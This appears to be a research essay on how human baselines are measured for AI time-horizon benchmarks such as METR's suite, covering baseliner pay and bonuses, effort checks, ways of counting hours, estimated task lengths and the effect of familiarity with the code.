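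The measured trend in AI progress is reliable only if specialists are faster than the baseliners by a similar factor on short and long tasks. Witkin suspects that specialists' advantage grows with task length, so using them as baseliners would cut the measured times most on long tasks and make AI progress look slower. The little evidence that Kwa and colleagues collected suggests the opposite. They timed their baseliners on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with time estimates for engineers who have had a few hours to get to know the code. On four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, baseliners took 33 minutes on average, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to that category. On two problems in the one-to-four-hour category, they took 132 minutes, compared with an assigned 120.

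On those figures, measuring against people who know the code would make AI progress look faster. Horizons based on the SWE-bench estimates double about every 70 days, against 143 days for METR's own tasks over a similar period. But six problems is a very small sample, and it compares newcomers with people who know the code, not ordinary researchers with outstanding ones. Witkin may still be right about long research tasks, where a good idea can save days. Evaluators could find out by asking a few leading specialists to attempt some of their longest tasks and publishing how the specialists' times compare with those of the usual baseliners.

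## Pay, bonuses and effort

Skilled people set a useful human baseline only if they try. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours on each task, so Kwa and colleagues expected them to succeed about half the time on eight-hour tasks. Instead, their success rate fell to half on tasks about 1.5 hours long. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to come from METR's pay scheme.

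Low effort by human participants makes the agent look better on timed tasks as well as scored ones. If people work slowly, a timed task seems longer than it is, and an agent that completes it is credited with too many hours of human work.

Measures that use people's failure rate directly are the most sensitive to how hard people try. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it succeeds more often than METR's baseliners did. Horizons defined this way double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. But every baseliner who quit out of boredom lowers the human success rate, which lengthens the model's horizon. The result in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore depends heavily on how motivated people were.

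### METR's pay scheme

METR's advert for contractors offered $100 an hour, and possibly more for people with substantial skill or experience. METR had recently raised the rate, so earlier baseliners earned less. The advert also offered two bonuses based on the average number of hours baseliners take to finish the task. Everyone who succeeds gets $50 for each hour of that average. The person who succeeds fastest gets $100 for each hour, but on a task with a continuous score the larger bonus goes to the highest scorer instead. If nobody succeeds, the baseliners split the larger bonus evenly.

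METR promised bonuses of up to $150 an hour, which a person can reach only by earning both the success bonus and the speed bonus. On a task with a four-hour average, the success bonus is $200 and the speed bonus is $400.

| Baseliner | Hours | Base pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes first | 3 | $300 | $200 | $400 | $900 | $300 |
| Finishes later | 5 | $500 | $200 | – | $700 | $140 |
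| Gives up | 4 | $400 | – | – | $400 | $100 |

The person who gave up would have earned $133 more if the other two had failed as well.

### How each payment can distort a baseline

Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly. The speed bonus counters this, but only for people who think they can win it. On the four-hour task, taking an extra hour earns $100, so it pays off if it lowers the chance of winning the $400 bonus by less than 25 percentage points.

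The speed bonus also encourages rushing. Rushing does little harm when a task has a clear test of success, though the recorded time is then shorter than it would be at a normal working pace, which makes the agent look worse by comparison. On a research task with a continuous score, the larger bonus rewards only the best work. A baseliner in third place earns nothing by raising a score from 50 to 55, so he may make little effort for the last two hours or gamble on a risky idea.

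The success bonus gives a baseliner little reason to continue once success looks unlikely. Suppose she has spent four hours on the task above and is stuck. She thinks another four hours would give her a 30% chance of success, but she would finish too late to be the fastest. She can expect to earn $400 in base pay and $60 in bonus for those hours, or $115 an hour. A new task of the same length, with an 80% chance of success and a one-in-three chance of being fastest, would pay about $173 an hour on average, so she gives up about $58 an hour by staying.

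METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that its pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. That may be tolerable on short software tasks, but it is worse for research, where people are often stuck for hours before they make progress. In PaperBench's trial, people outperformed o1 only after 24 hours, so a scheme that encouraged them to give up when stuck could have removed their lead.

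Hours may be inflated wherever METR relied on reported times instead of timed attempts. METR's call for new tasks, *Bounty*, set a base price of $3,000 for a task that would take ten hours for an experienced engineer earning $100 an hour. At that ratio, each extra estimated hour adds $300 to the price. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* confirms that the contributor and the playtester he recruited both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. He says both were honest but dislikes the incentive. He also points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of his task and 10 for the hard one.

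Padded hours have probably had little effect on the trend so far. METR estimated the length of only 21 tasks without successful baselines, and the trend barely changed when the contributor removed estimated tasks from the analysis. He suspects that most of them were too hard for any model to solve. If so, errors in their length would matter more as models improve.

### Marketplace rates and laboratory salaries

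Mercor, the talent marketplace, pays less than METR did. Mercor's *ML Research Engineer*, a repost of its advert for baseliners on open-ended ML research tasks, offers $75 to $90 an hour. An outside job site labels another copy, Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, "$82.5/task", but the same page later gives $82.50 an hour, the midpoint of the hourly range. The site's labels are unreliable. It also shows "$85/task" for Mercor's *ML Engineer (Coding Agent Experience)*, which pays $400 for each accepted task of about two to three hours.

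Mercor's baseliner adverts list no bonus for speed or quality. Flat pay doesn't push stuck baseliners to leave, but it also gives baseliners no financial reason to do well, except during the work trial, which leads to a longer contract. Paying only for accepted work, as in the $400 job, would be worse for baselines, because people would avoid the hardest tasks or abandon them early.

Laboratories pay their own researchers much more. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) advertises early-career jobs with a base salary of $295,000 a year. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* lists $350,000 to $850,000. The table converts salaries to hourly pay by assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It understates what laboratory staff earn because it leaves out equity, although long working weeks would lower their hourly figures.

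| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Baseliner, Mercor | $75–90 |
| Comparable ML projects, Mercor | $70–120 |
| Baseliner who fails, METR | $100 |
| Baseliner who succeeds in the average time, METR | $150 |
| Evaluations research engineer, OpenAI | $103–190 |
| Early-career researcher, OpenAI | $148 |
| Research engineer on the Codex coding agent, OpenAI | $190–250 |
| Pretraining research engineer, Anthropic | $175–425 |

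A METR baseliner who succeeded in the average time earned about as much per hour as a new OpenAI researcher, while Mercor's baseliners earn roughly half as much. The experts in TasteVal had salaries averaging $119 an hour, which falls in between. A researcher who could earn twice as much elsewhere has little financial reason to work through a frustrating seventh hour, but a doctoral student may find $80 an hour generous and work hard for it. The hourly rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports what the baseliners usually earn.

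Rules against using AI can also make the work unattractive. *cyborg evals* quotes a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers had held back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. In its update on that study, METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay to improve compliance. If developers dislike working without AI, a baseline that bans AI may need higher pay just to get ordinary effort.

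### Do bonuses improve the work?

There is little controlled evidence on this question, and the most relevant experiment does not support using bonuses. *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (Bershadskyy, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 67 participants, recruited from a German computer science faculty, to three pay schemes. All participants looked for three bugs planted in a short program and could submit an answer at any time.

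The flat-pay group got €30 each. The team-bonus group got €25 plus €2.50 for each bug their team found on average. People in the prize group got €20, plus €30 if they found all three bugs, but lost €0.20 for every minute they spent and €1 for every line they marked as faulty. Accuracy in the table is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed bugs and false alarms.

| Pay scheme | Accuracy | Average time |
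|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s |
| Team bonus | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s |
| Prize, with charges for time | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, since the sample was only large enough to detect very large effects. The only clear result, after correcting for multiple comparisons, is that the prize group worked for less time than the team-bonus group.

The prize scheme is the closest to METR's, because it also rewards complete success and speed. A participant who expected to need another 15 minutes and three marks had to give up €6 for a chance at €30, which is worth it only if that chance is above 20%. People in this group found 0.59 of the three bugs on average, so stopping was the sensible choice for most of them. Bershadskyy and colleagues suggest that some did not try to find every bug, which resembles what Kwa and colleagues saw among METR's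 contractors.

Little of this carries over directly to day-long research. The participants were mostly students who worked for about 15 minutes, and none of them could leave for a better-paid task. Persistence probably matters more over eight hours, so incentives might have larger effects, good or bad. In an exploratory analysis, participants who took longer were more accurate, which is a reason to worry about any scheme that hurries people through research. The experiment supports caution about all-or-nothing prizes, but it can't show that flat pay is better.

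A direct test on research tasks would be expensive. Two groups of 22 people, each working eight hours at $100 an hour, would cost about $35,000 before bonuses, and the study would again detect only very large effects. By comparison, one METR researcher says METR spent over $150,000 on baselining for the time-horizon paper.

Evaluators also have to decide what kind of effort they want to measure. Bershadskyy and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners about pay, and 15 received only a fixed wage, so a baseliner competing for a $400 prize works under conditions that many professionals never face. Flat pay is closer to ordinary working conditions and suits the question of whether an agent could replace a typical employee. If the claim is that an agent beats the best that people can do, it would be better to pay baseliners for each improvement in the score, so that those who can't win still have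 a reason to continue.

### Checking for effort

The length of an attempt is a poor guide to effort. In the bug experiment, people who reported being more engaged tended to finish sooner. PaperBench's timesheets counted unattended runs, so logged hours could include time when the person was asleep.

Recordings are better evidence of effort than a timer alone, which can make people look slow when they are working normally. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio and reviewed them by hand, mainly to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues also annotated 50 recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, and over a quarter reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port.

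A reviewer can look for signs of low effort, such as long idle stretches, finished experiments that nobody opens, or a submission made with half the time budget left. Graded copies of the work at several points, which Starace and colleagues collected for PaperBench, would also show whether the score stopped rising long before the end. Mercor requires a recording of the full session and a questionnaire before and after each task, which lets evaluators ask why someone stopped. The reason isn't always clear from a recording. Kwa and colleagues write that some people gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

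Being watched could change how people work. About half the participants in the bug experiment worked with eye trackers, and Bershadskyy and colleagues found no sign that this affected their accuracy, though the groups were small.

Evaluators must decide whether to count the weak attempts they find. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, removing failures, attempts at tasks outside the set they used, and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. Their RE-Bench average covers only runs of seven to nine hours, so people who quit after three hours don't lower it, but people who made little effort for the full eight still can.

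Excluding low-effort attempts can reverse a result. Suppose three baseliners score 60, 50 and 20, and the last of them left after two of the eight hours. The average is 43 with that attempt and 55 without it, so an agent that scores 48 beats the human average only if the attempt is counted. Evaluators should therefore set the exclusion rule before they see any scores, and base it on how people worked, because a rule that removes low scores would also remove people who tried hard and did badly. Publishing both averages would show readers how much the exclusions matter.

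## How long people get and how the hours are counted

The length of a baseliner's attempt depends on which hours the evaluator counts. Calendar time runs from the start of the task to the submission, including nights. Active hours are the hours the person works. Unattended machine time is the time experiments run while the person does something else. GPU-hours measure processor use, so two GPUs running for ten hours use 20 GPU-hours.

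### One attempt on four clocks

Suppose a researcher starts a task on Monday at 9 a.m. and submits her result on Thursday at 5 p.m. She works for 14 hours, and her experiments run for 20 hours on two GPUs. Five of those 20 hours overlap with her working hours. An agent runs the same experiments and gets the same result. It takes 2 hours to read, plan and write code, and waits 20 hours for its runs.

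| What the evaluator counts | Researcher | Agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 80 hours | 22 hours | Agent 3.6 times as fast |
| Active hours plus unattended time | 29 hours | 22 hours | Agent 1.3 times as fast |
| Active hours | 14 hours | 2 hours | Agent 7 times as fast |
| GPU-hours | 40 | 40 | No difference |

Comparing the researcher's 14 active hours with the agent's 22 hours from start to finish would make the agent look slower. This comparison is easy to make because people record their working hours, while computers log an agent's total running time.

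Active hours determine the cost of labour, and calendar time determines how soon a laboratory has its result. GPU-hours matter most when processors are scarcer than researchers. PaperBench's timesheets correspond to the second row, a measure that doesn't suit claims about labour or delivery dates very well.

An eight-hour limit can mean eight hours in one sitting or eight active hours spread over several days. In one sitting, a three-hour training run takes up more than a third of the time, unless the person has other useful work to do while it runs. Someone who spreads the hours over five days can start a run each evening and test ideas that the first person has no time for. Capping GPU-hours, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in TasteVal, removes much of this difference because it limits the experiments directly.

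The time horizon is based only on how long tasks take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go.

### When the budget decides the winner

Suppose an agent has 20 · (1 − e^(−t)) points after t hours, so it improves quickly and then levels off just below 20. A person spends two hours reading and then gains 3 points an hour.

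| Time budget | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 17 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 20 | 30 |

The person overtakes the agent after about 8.7 hours, so an evaluator would report that the agent beats a human expert if the budget were eight hours, but that it falls well short of one if the budget were twelve. In PaperBench, people overtook the agent later, after 24 hours.

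RE-Bench is the best-known set of ML tasks with an eight-hour limit. The first version of the time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), describes it as seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a fine-tuning program faster or repairing a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words). Baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could, whereas on METR's other long tasks they tried to reach a set score quickly.

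The same reversal happens when the budget is set in money. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already fast version of the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two most successful models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. METR estimates that each 1% takes about $2,500 of human labour, so people would gain about 4% for $10,000. With $2,000 to spend, the best agent would probably have been ahead.

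The human side of that comparison has to include unsuccessful work. The speedrun's public list shows only improvements that worked, but the two contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Counting only the hours behind successful ideas would greatly understate the human effort each improvement took.

Longer time budgets are expensive. At $100 an hour, three people working eight hours each cost $2,400 per task before bonuses, and three people working 48 hours each cost $14,400. Cost also affects which tasks evaluators choose. Kwa and colleagues write that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. Grading the work at several points, as Starace and colleagues did, shows whether human and model scores cross within the time budget, but they could still cross later.

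### How METR turns attempts into a task length

METR times people doing the tasks. For tasks of about a minute or more, outside contractors work in the same software environment as the agents and try to finish quickly. For 66 shorter tasks, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, METR employees answer in a custom web app. The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much to time a two-second task accurately. Staff attempt each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in question three times.

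The app starts timing after the employee has read the general instructions, but on longer tasks the time includes reading, which can take up much of a short attempt. This may partly explain why *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

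METR then discards failed attempts. On a task with a continuous score, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a target that METR set beforehand. The exception is RE-Bench, where the pass mark is an average human score, so many of the people who were averaged must have scored below it. An "eight-hour" RE-Bench task is therefore one that a baseliner passes perhaps half the time in eight hours, while other "eight-hour" tasks in the data took successful baseliners about eight hours.

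METR combines the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n times. Kwa and colleagues prefer it to an ordinary average because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and because it predicts agents' success better. One very slow person also affects it less.

For tasks without a usable human time, METR's researchers estimate one. They consider how long similar tasks took, and how long people took in quality-assurance runs, which check that a task works but don't follow the rules for baselines. In the original suite, all 21 tasks with estimated times came from HCAST.

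### What happens to the people who give up

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean for all four is at least (2 × 4 × 8 × 8)^(1/4), or 4.8 hours. An agent that completes this task gets credit for a 2.8-hour task, even though the typical time for these four people is probably much longer.

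Survival analysis can use the incomplete attempts. Medical researchers use it to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here it treats each person who gave up as needing more than 8 hours. If times are log-normal, the most likely typical time for this group is about 7 hours. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the method assumes that those who gave up would have finished eventually. Even so, the result shows how much information METR discards by ignoring incomplete attempts.

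Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for discarding failures. Measuring how the chance of success on each task rises with time would take far more attempts than they could collect. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. The second reason applies well to someone who leaves after an hour, but less well to someone who works hard for eight hours without solving the problem, which may be equally hard for agents.

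Ignoring failed attempts makes tasks look shorter and agents look less capable. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, and they say it may lead them to underestimate how fast models are improving. Baseliners' lack of context has the opposite effect, but the two biases needn't cancel out on any particular task.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to METR's use of the same 50% success rate for tasks of every length. People succeed less often on longer tasks, so a fixed rate becomes a harder standard for agents as tasks get longer. The criticism is fair, but the post proposes using METR's own human success rates instead, and these are too low a standard for a claim of human parity because so many baseliners gave up early.

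### Few long tasks have measured times

METR has little timing data on long tasks, which matter most for current models. Its larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, released in January (METR, 2026), has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and METR estimated the times for the other 26.

The new suite also produced narrower error margins, but they don't cover errors in the human times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range went from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. METR calculates these ranges by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and of the agents' runs, but keeps the length assigned to each task fixed. If all 26 estimates were too long by the same factor, the calculation would not reveal it.

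Like a pool of slow baseliners, such an error would distort claims about a particular model more than it would distort forecasts.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) considers how its results would change if a task's difficulty for AI could differ from the time it takes humans. METR calls the effect unclear but thinks it is relatively unlikely to move the results outside the existing error margins. This is weak reassurance because those margins are wide. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a range of 5 to 66 hours, mainly because the suite has too few tasks that the model can't do. METR now warns on its tracker page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

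The original suite had few tasks even at moderate lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but on none of the six between two and four hours, and its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. With so few tasks, an error in the human time for one or two of them could noticeably change a model's horizon.

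Replies to that post show how much METR's exponential trend depends on the human times. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, explains that models' raw scores rise roughly in a straight line, while the lengths of METR's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each step up in score therefore multiplies the horizon. Another commenter gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 70%, yet Opus had about twice the horizon. The five-point difference became a doubling because of the hours assigned to the tasks, so those hours need to be accurate.

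METR updated its measurements again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. The article also describes the suite as tasks that people had completed too, with difficulty based on how long they took. That description would have been wrong for 26 of January's 31 long tasks.

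METR has little choice but to estimate completion times for very long tasks instead of measuring them. Three people working 100 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $30,000 for a single task, and with typical success rates METR might get only one usable completion time.

### How far off the estimates are

For *APEX-Agents*, experts estimated how long each of the benchmark's 480 tasks would take a professional. Other experts, who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks, then did 96 of them from scratch. The average estimate for those 96 was 1.70 hours and the average actual time was 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 0.33 hours, or 24%, too long. *APEX-Agents* overstates the error as 0.45 hours, or 33%, because it subtracts 1.37 hours from 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks.

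An error of 24% is small next to the other uncertainties in time horizons, but the error is probably larger for ML research. The 24% figure comes from banking, consulting and law tasks that took one or two hours. Research time is harder to estimate because nobody knows beforehand how many experiments will fail. The average can also hide large errors. If someone estimates 1 hour for a task that takes 3, and 3 hours for a task that takes 1, their average estimate is exactly right.

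Estimates can also be too short, at least for newcomers to the code, as Kwa and colleagues found on easy SWE-bench problems. *APEX-Agents* therefore doesn't justify reducing every estimate by a quarter.

A cheaper approach is to have AI models estimate the hours. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual ML tasks, uses this approach because its creator couldn't afford to pay people. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five accuracy levels, from 25% to 95%. The models saw the task description and, where available, examples of code that had reached various scores. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

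He also made his own estimates for three of the tasks before seeing the models' estimates. His were about a third as long as theirs at the lowest accuracy and about an eighth as long at the highest. He suspects the models overestimate most when they predict weeks or months, because a person with that much time could find a shortcut, such as labelling the data by hand.

Based on the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML. Adjusting those estimates to match the creator's own makes horizons three to eight times shorter, but lengthens the doubling time only from 4.8 months to 5.7. The estimates may be good enough for a rough trend, but they can't support a claim that a model matches people on 38-hour tasks. Adjusting them doesn't fix this, because the adjustment relies on one person's guesses about three tasks that nobody has timed.

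For the speedrun, METR also asked Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each improvement, and its answer was close to the 16 hours per 1% implied by the interviews. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but neither method timed anyone, and both could leave out time spent on the same failed experiments.

Developers' internal figures depend on estimates too. OpenAI reports that its agents' success on research tasks estimated to take people four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If OpenAI's estimates were too long by the same proportion as those in *APEX-Agents*, these tasks would take people about 3.2 to 6.4 hours. If they were as inflated as the WeirdML creator thinks the models' estimates were, many would take less than two hours. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by timing people on a random fifth of the tasks, as Mercor did for *APEX-Agents*, and publishing the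 estimated and actual time for each.

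## Familiarity with the code and the research area

Even when an attempt is carefully timed, the result depends on what the baseliner knew beforehand. Someone who wrote a training program may fix it in minutes, while an equally skilled person who has never seen the code must first work out how it runs. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and agents, but cautions that most real work relies on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code.

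### What a newcomer doesn't know

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees have but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. In their example, a software maintainer fixing a bug may guess the cause from past bugs, find the faulty lines quickly, and know whether her organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Familiarity with an ML task can mean knowing the code, the research area, or the evaluation itself. Someone who knows the code can tell which settings are safe to change and which odd-looking lines are there for a reason. Someone who knows the research area can tell which ideas people have tried and how big an improvement to expect. Someone who knows the evaluation can launch a job on its machines, submit the work, and tell which mistakes lose marks. On TasteVal's web-text task, an expert on multilingual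 training text could still waste GPU-hours because she had never seen the training program.

Evaluators recruit outsiders mainly for their knowledge of ML, so outsiders usually know something about the research area. They rarely know the code, which is often private or written for the evaluation, and few have used the evaluator's platform before. A laboratory's staff have all of this knowledge when the tasks come from their own work, because they or their colleagues wrote the code and they run experiments with the same tools every day. They lose much of that advantage on another organization's benchmark, so describing baseliners as "laboratory staff" doesn't fully convey how familiar they were with the tasks.

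### One task, two lengths

Suppose a laboratory wants its training program to load data faster. A newcomer spends three hours on onboarding, learning how the code is organized and how to start a test run, and a fourth on the change itself. An engineer who works on the program every day needs only the one hour for the change.

An agent succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks like this one. Its time horizon is about four hours when measured against newcomers but about one hour when measured against insiders. If horizons double every seven months, the difference equals 14 months of progress, although the agent's results are the same in both cases.

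The right figure depends on who would otherwise do the job. People who already know the code do most of the research inside AI companies, so a claim that agents could replace them should be based on the one-hour figure.

People also need onboarding only once per codebase. Over n similar jobs in the same code, the newcomer averages 1 + 3/n hours per job, which is four hours for one job and 1.5 hours each for six. An evaluator who gives each person one task per codebase includes the full onboarding time in every measurement.

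Onboarding at a company takes far longer than three hours. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute economic value. This is one reason they chose month-long tasks as a milestone for their forecasts, since an AI that could complete such tasks might be able to learn a company's context as a new employee does.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

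Kwa and colleagues used METR's own software to measure the effect of context. They took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) whose solutions models could not have seen in training, and split one in two to make six tasks. They recorded how long the maintainers took, and give contractors' times for four of the tasks.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
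|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash when saving a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of the split issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Maintainers graded the work as they would any proposed change to the software. A grade of 1 means they would accept it as it was, 0.75 means they had only small complaints, and 0.25 means it needed minor changes first. The contractors took a total of 356 minutes to do work that took the maintainers 35, about ten times as long. The true gap on the weighting task is wider than the table shows, because the contractor's version still wasn't acceptable after 113 minutes.

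The extra time varies much less than the ratio. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20, which looks like a fixed onboarding time of about 80 minutes. Onboarding time probably grows with the task, though, since longer tasks tend to involve more of the code. If it were fixed, a newcomer would need about 9 hours 20 minutes for a task that takes a maintainer eight hours, and familiarity would hardly matter on long tasks. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, and the only one that took a maintainer hours (235 minutes) has no contractor time.

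Dividing METR's published horizons by ten on this evidence would be a mistake, because the benchmark tasks require little context by design, whereas these issues came from METR's daily work. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates only that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

The meaning of an agent's result on these issues depends on which time is used as the task's length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five of its attempts at the half of the split issue in the table, which could count as success at a 5-minute task or a 69-minute one. Three models, including o1, failed the commenting task in all of their combined total of about 30 attempts. Because o1 had a measured horizon of 39 minutes, its failure would be surprising for a 5-minute task but not for a 93-minute one.

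Contractors and models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the code used, and asked what DVC (a program for tracking versions of data) was or what bootstrapping meant. The models knew such things but had trouble with the wider context of a working codebase. The contractors' times still predicted the models' success reasonably well, but they may not do so for newer agents that are better at navigating large projects.

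### Experienced developers with and without AI

In METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

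Each developer listed real issues to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported their own working times. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took about two hours each.

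Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They found that S was +19%, meaning that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from about 2% to 40%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for this using the developers' forecasts. Before the work, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

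Deep familiarity seems to be part of the reason AI slowed developers down. For the later half of the issues, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of task and how much reference material they would need. AI slowed them down more on issues they knew well and that needed little reference material. One developer estimated that AI had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before, while another, writing about specialized code he maintained, thought there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Several complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange line had to stay to support older data. Becker and colleagues call the evidence from the ratings moderate and warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

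This suggests that insiders set a much higher baseline than newcomers, partly because insiders know things that no task description contains. The trial does not show how large this advantage is, because all its participants were insiders.

The trial also doesn't show how well agents work alone. A developer who writes prompts, waits for output and checks it may take longer than they would without AI, even if the AI could have solved the issue unaided. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, but neither figure measures what an agent would have produced alone. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of the same projects, but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules.

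METR later had four maintainers of three public projects review 296 changes that AI agents had written unaided, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). According to a review of Kwa and colleagues' paper, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, because they ignored the project's conventions, broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Newcomers would probably fail some of these reviews too, as the contractor with the grade of 0.25 did. A baseline that counts only whether the tests pass leaves out much of what insiders know, so it makes both newcomers and agents look closer to insiders than they are.

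The 19% slowdown is also out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both margins of error extend to a 9% slowdown. The real time saving was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable, partly because many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once.

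### How to make baseliners less like newcomers

An evaluator can pay baseliners to read the code and the relevant papers before timing starts, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with a literature review for TasteVal. In the data-loading example, three hours of paid preparation and one timed hour cost as much as four timed hours, so the evaluator can start timing later without spending more. With enough preparation, the evaluator can compare the agent's result with the work of someone already on the project. But preparation can't replace five years of work on a codebase, so on projects like those in Becker and colleagues' trial, even a well-prepared newcomer would be easier to outperform than a maintainer. The agent should also get the same reading material, or the preparation gives the baseliners an advantage.

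Practice tasks let baseliners learn unfamiliar tools and rules before the real task. A baseliner who has already launched a job and submitted an answer once won't lose half an hour to it later. This matters most for short tasks, where instructions and submission can take up most of the time. Practice also removes an imbalance between baseliners and agents, because METR developed the software around its agents on a separate set of practice tasks. After a few practice tasks, a difference in scores reflects skill at ML more than experience with the platform.

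Giving people tasks in their specialty makes a comparison with specialists fair, but it addresses only familiarity with the research area. An expert in reinforcement learning still doesn't know a laboratory's private training code. This matching works better in PaperBench, where everyone writes the code from scratch.

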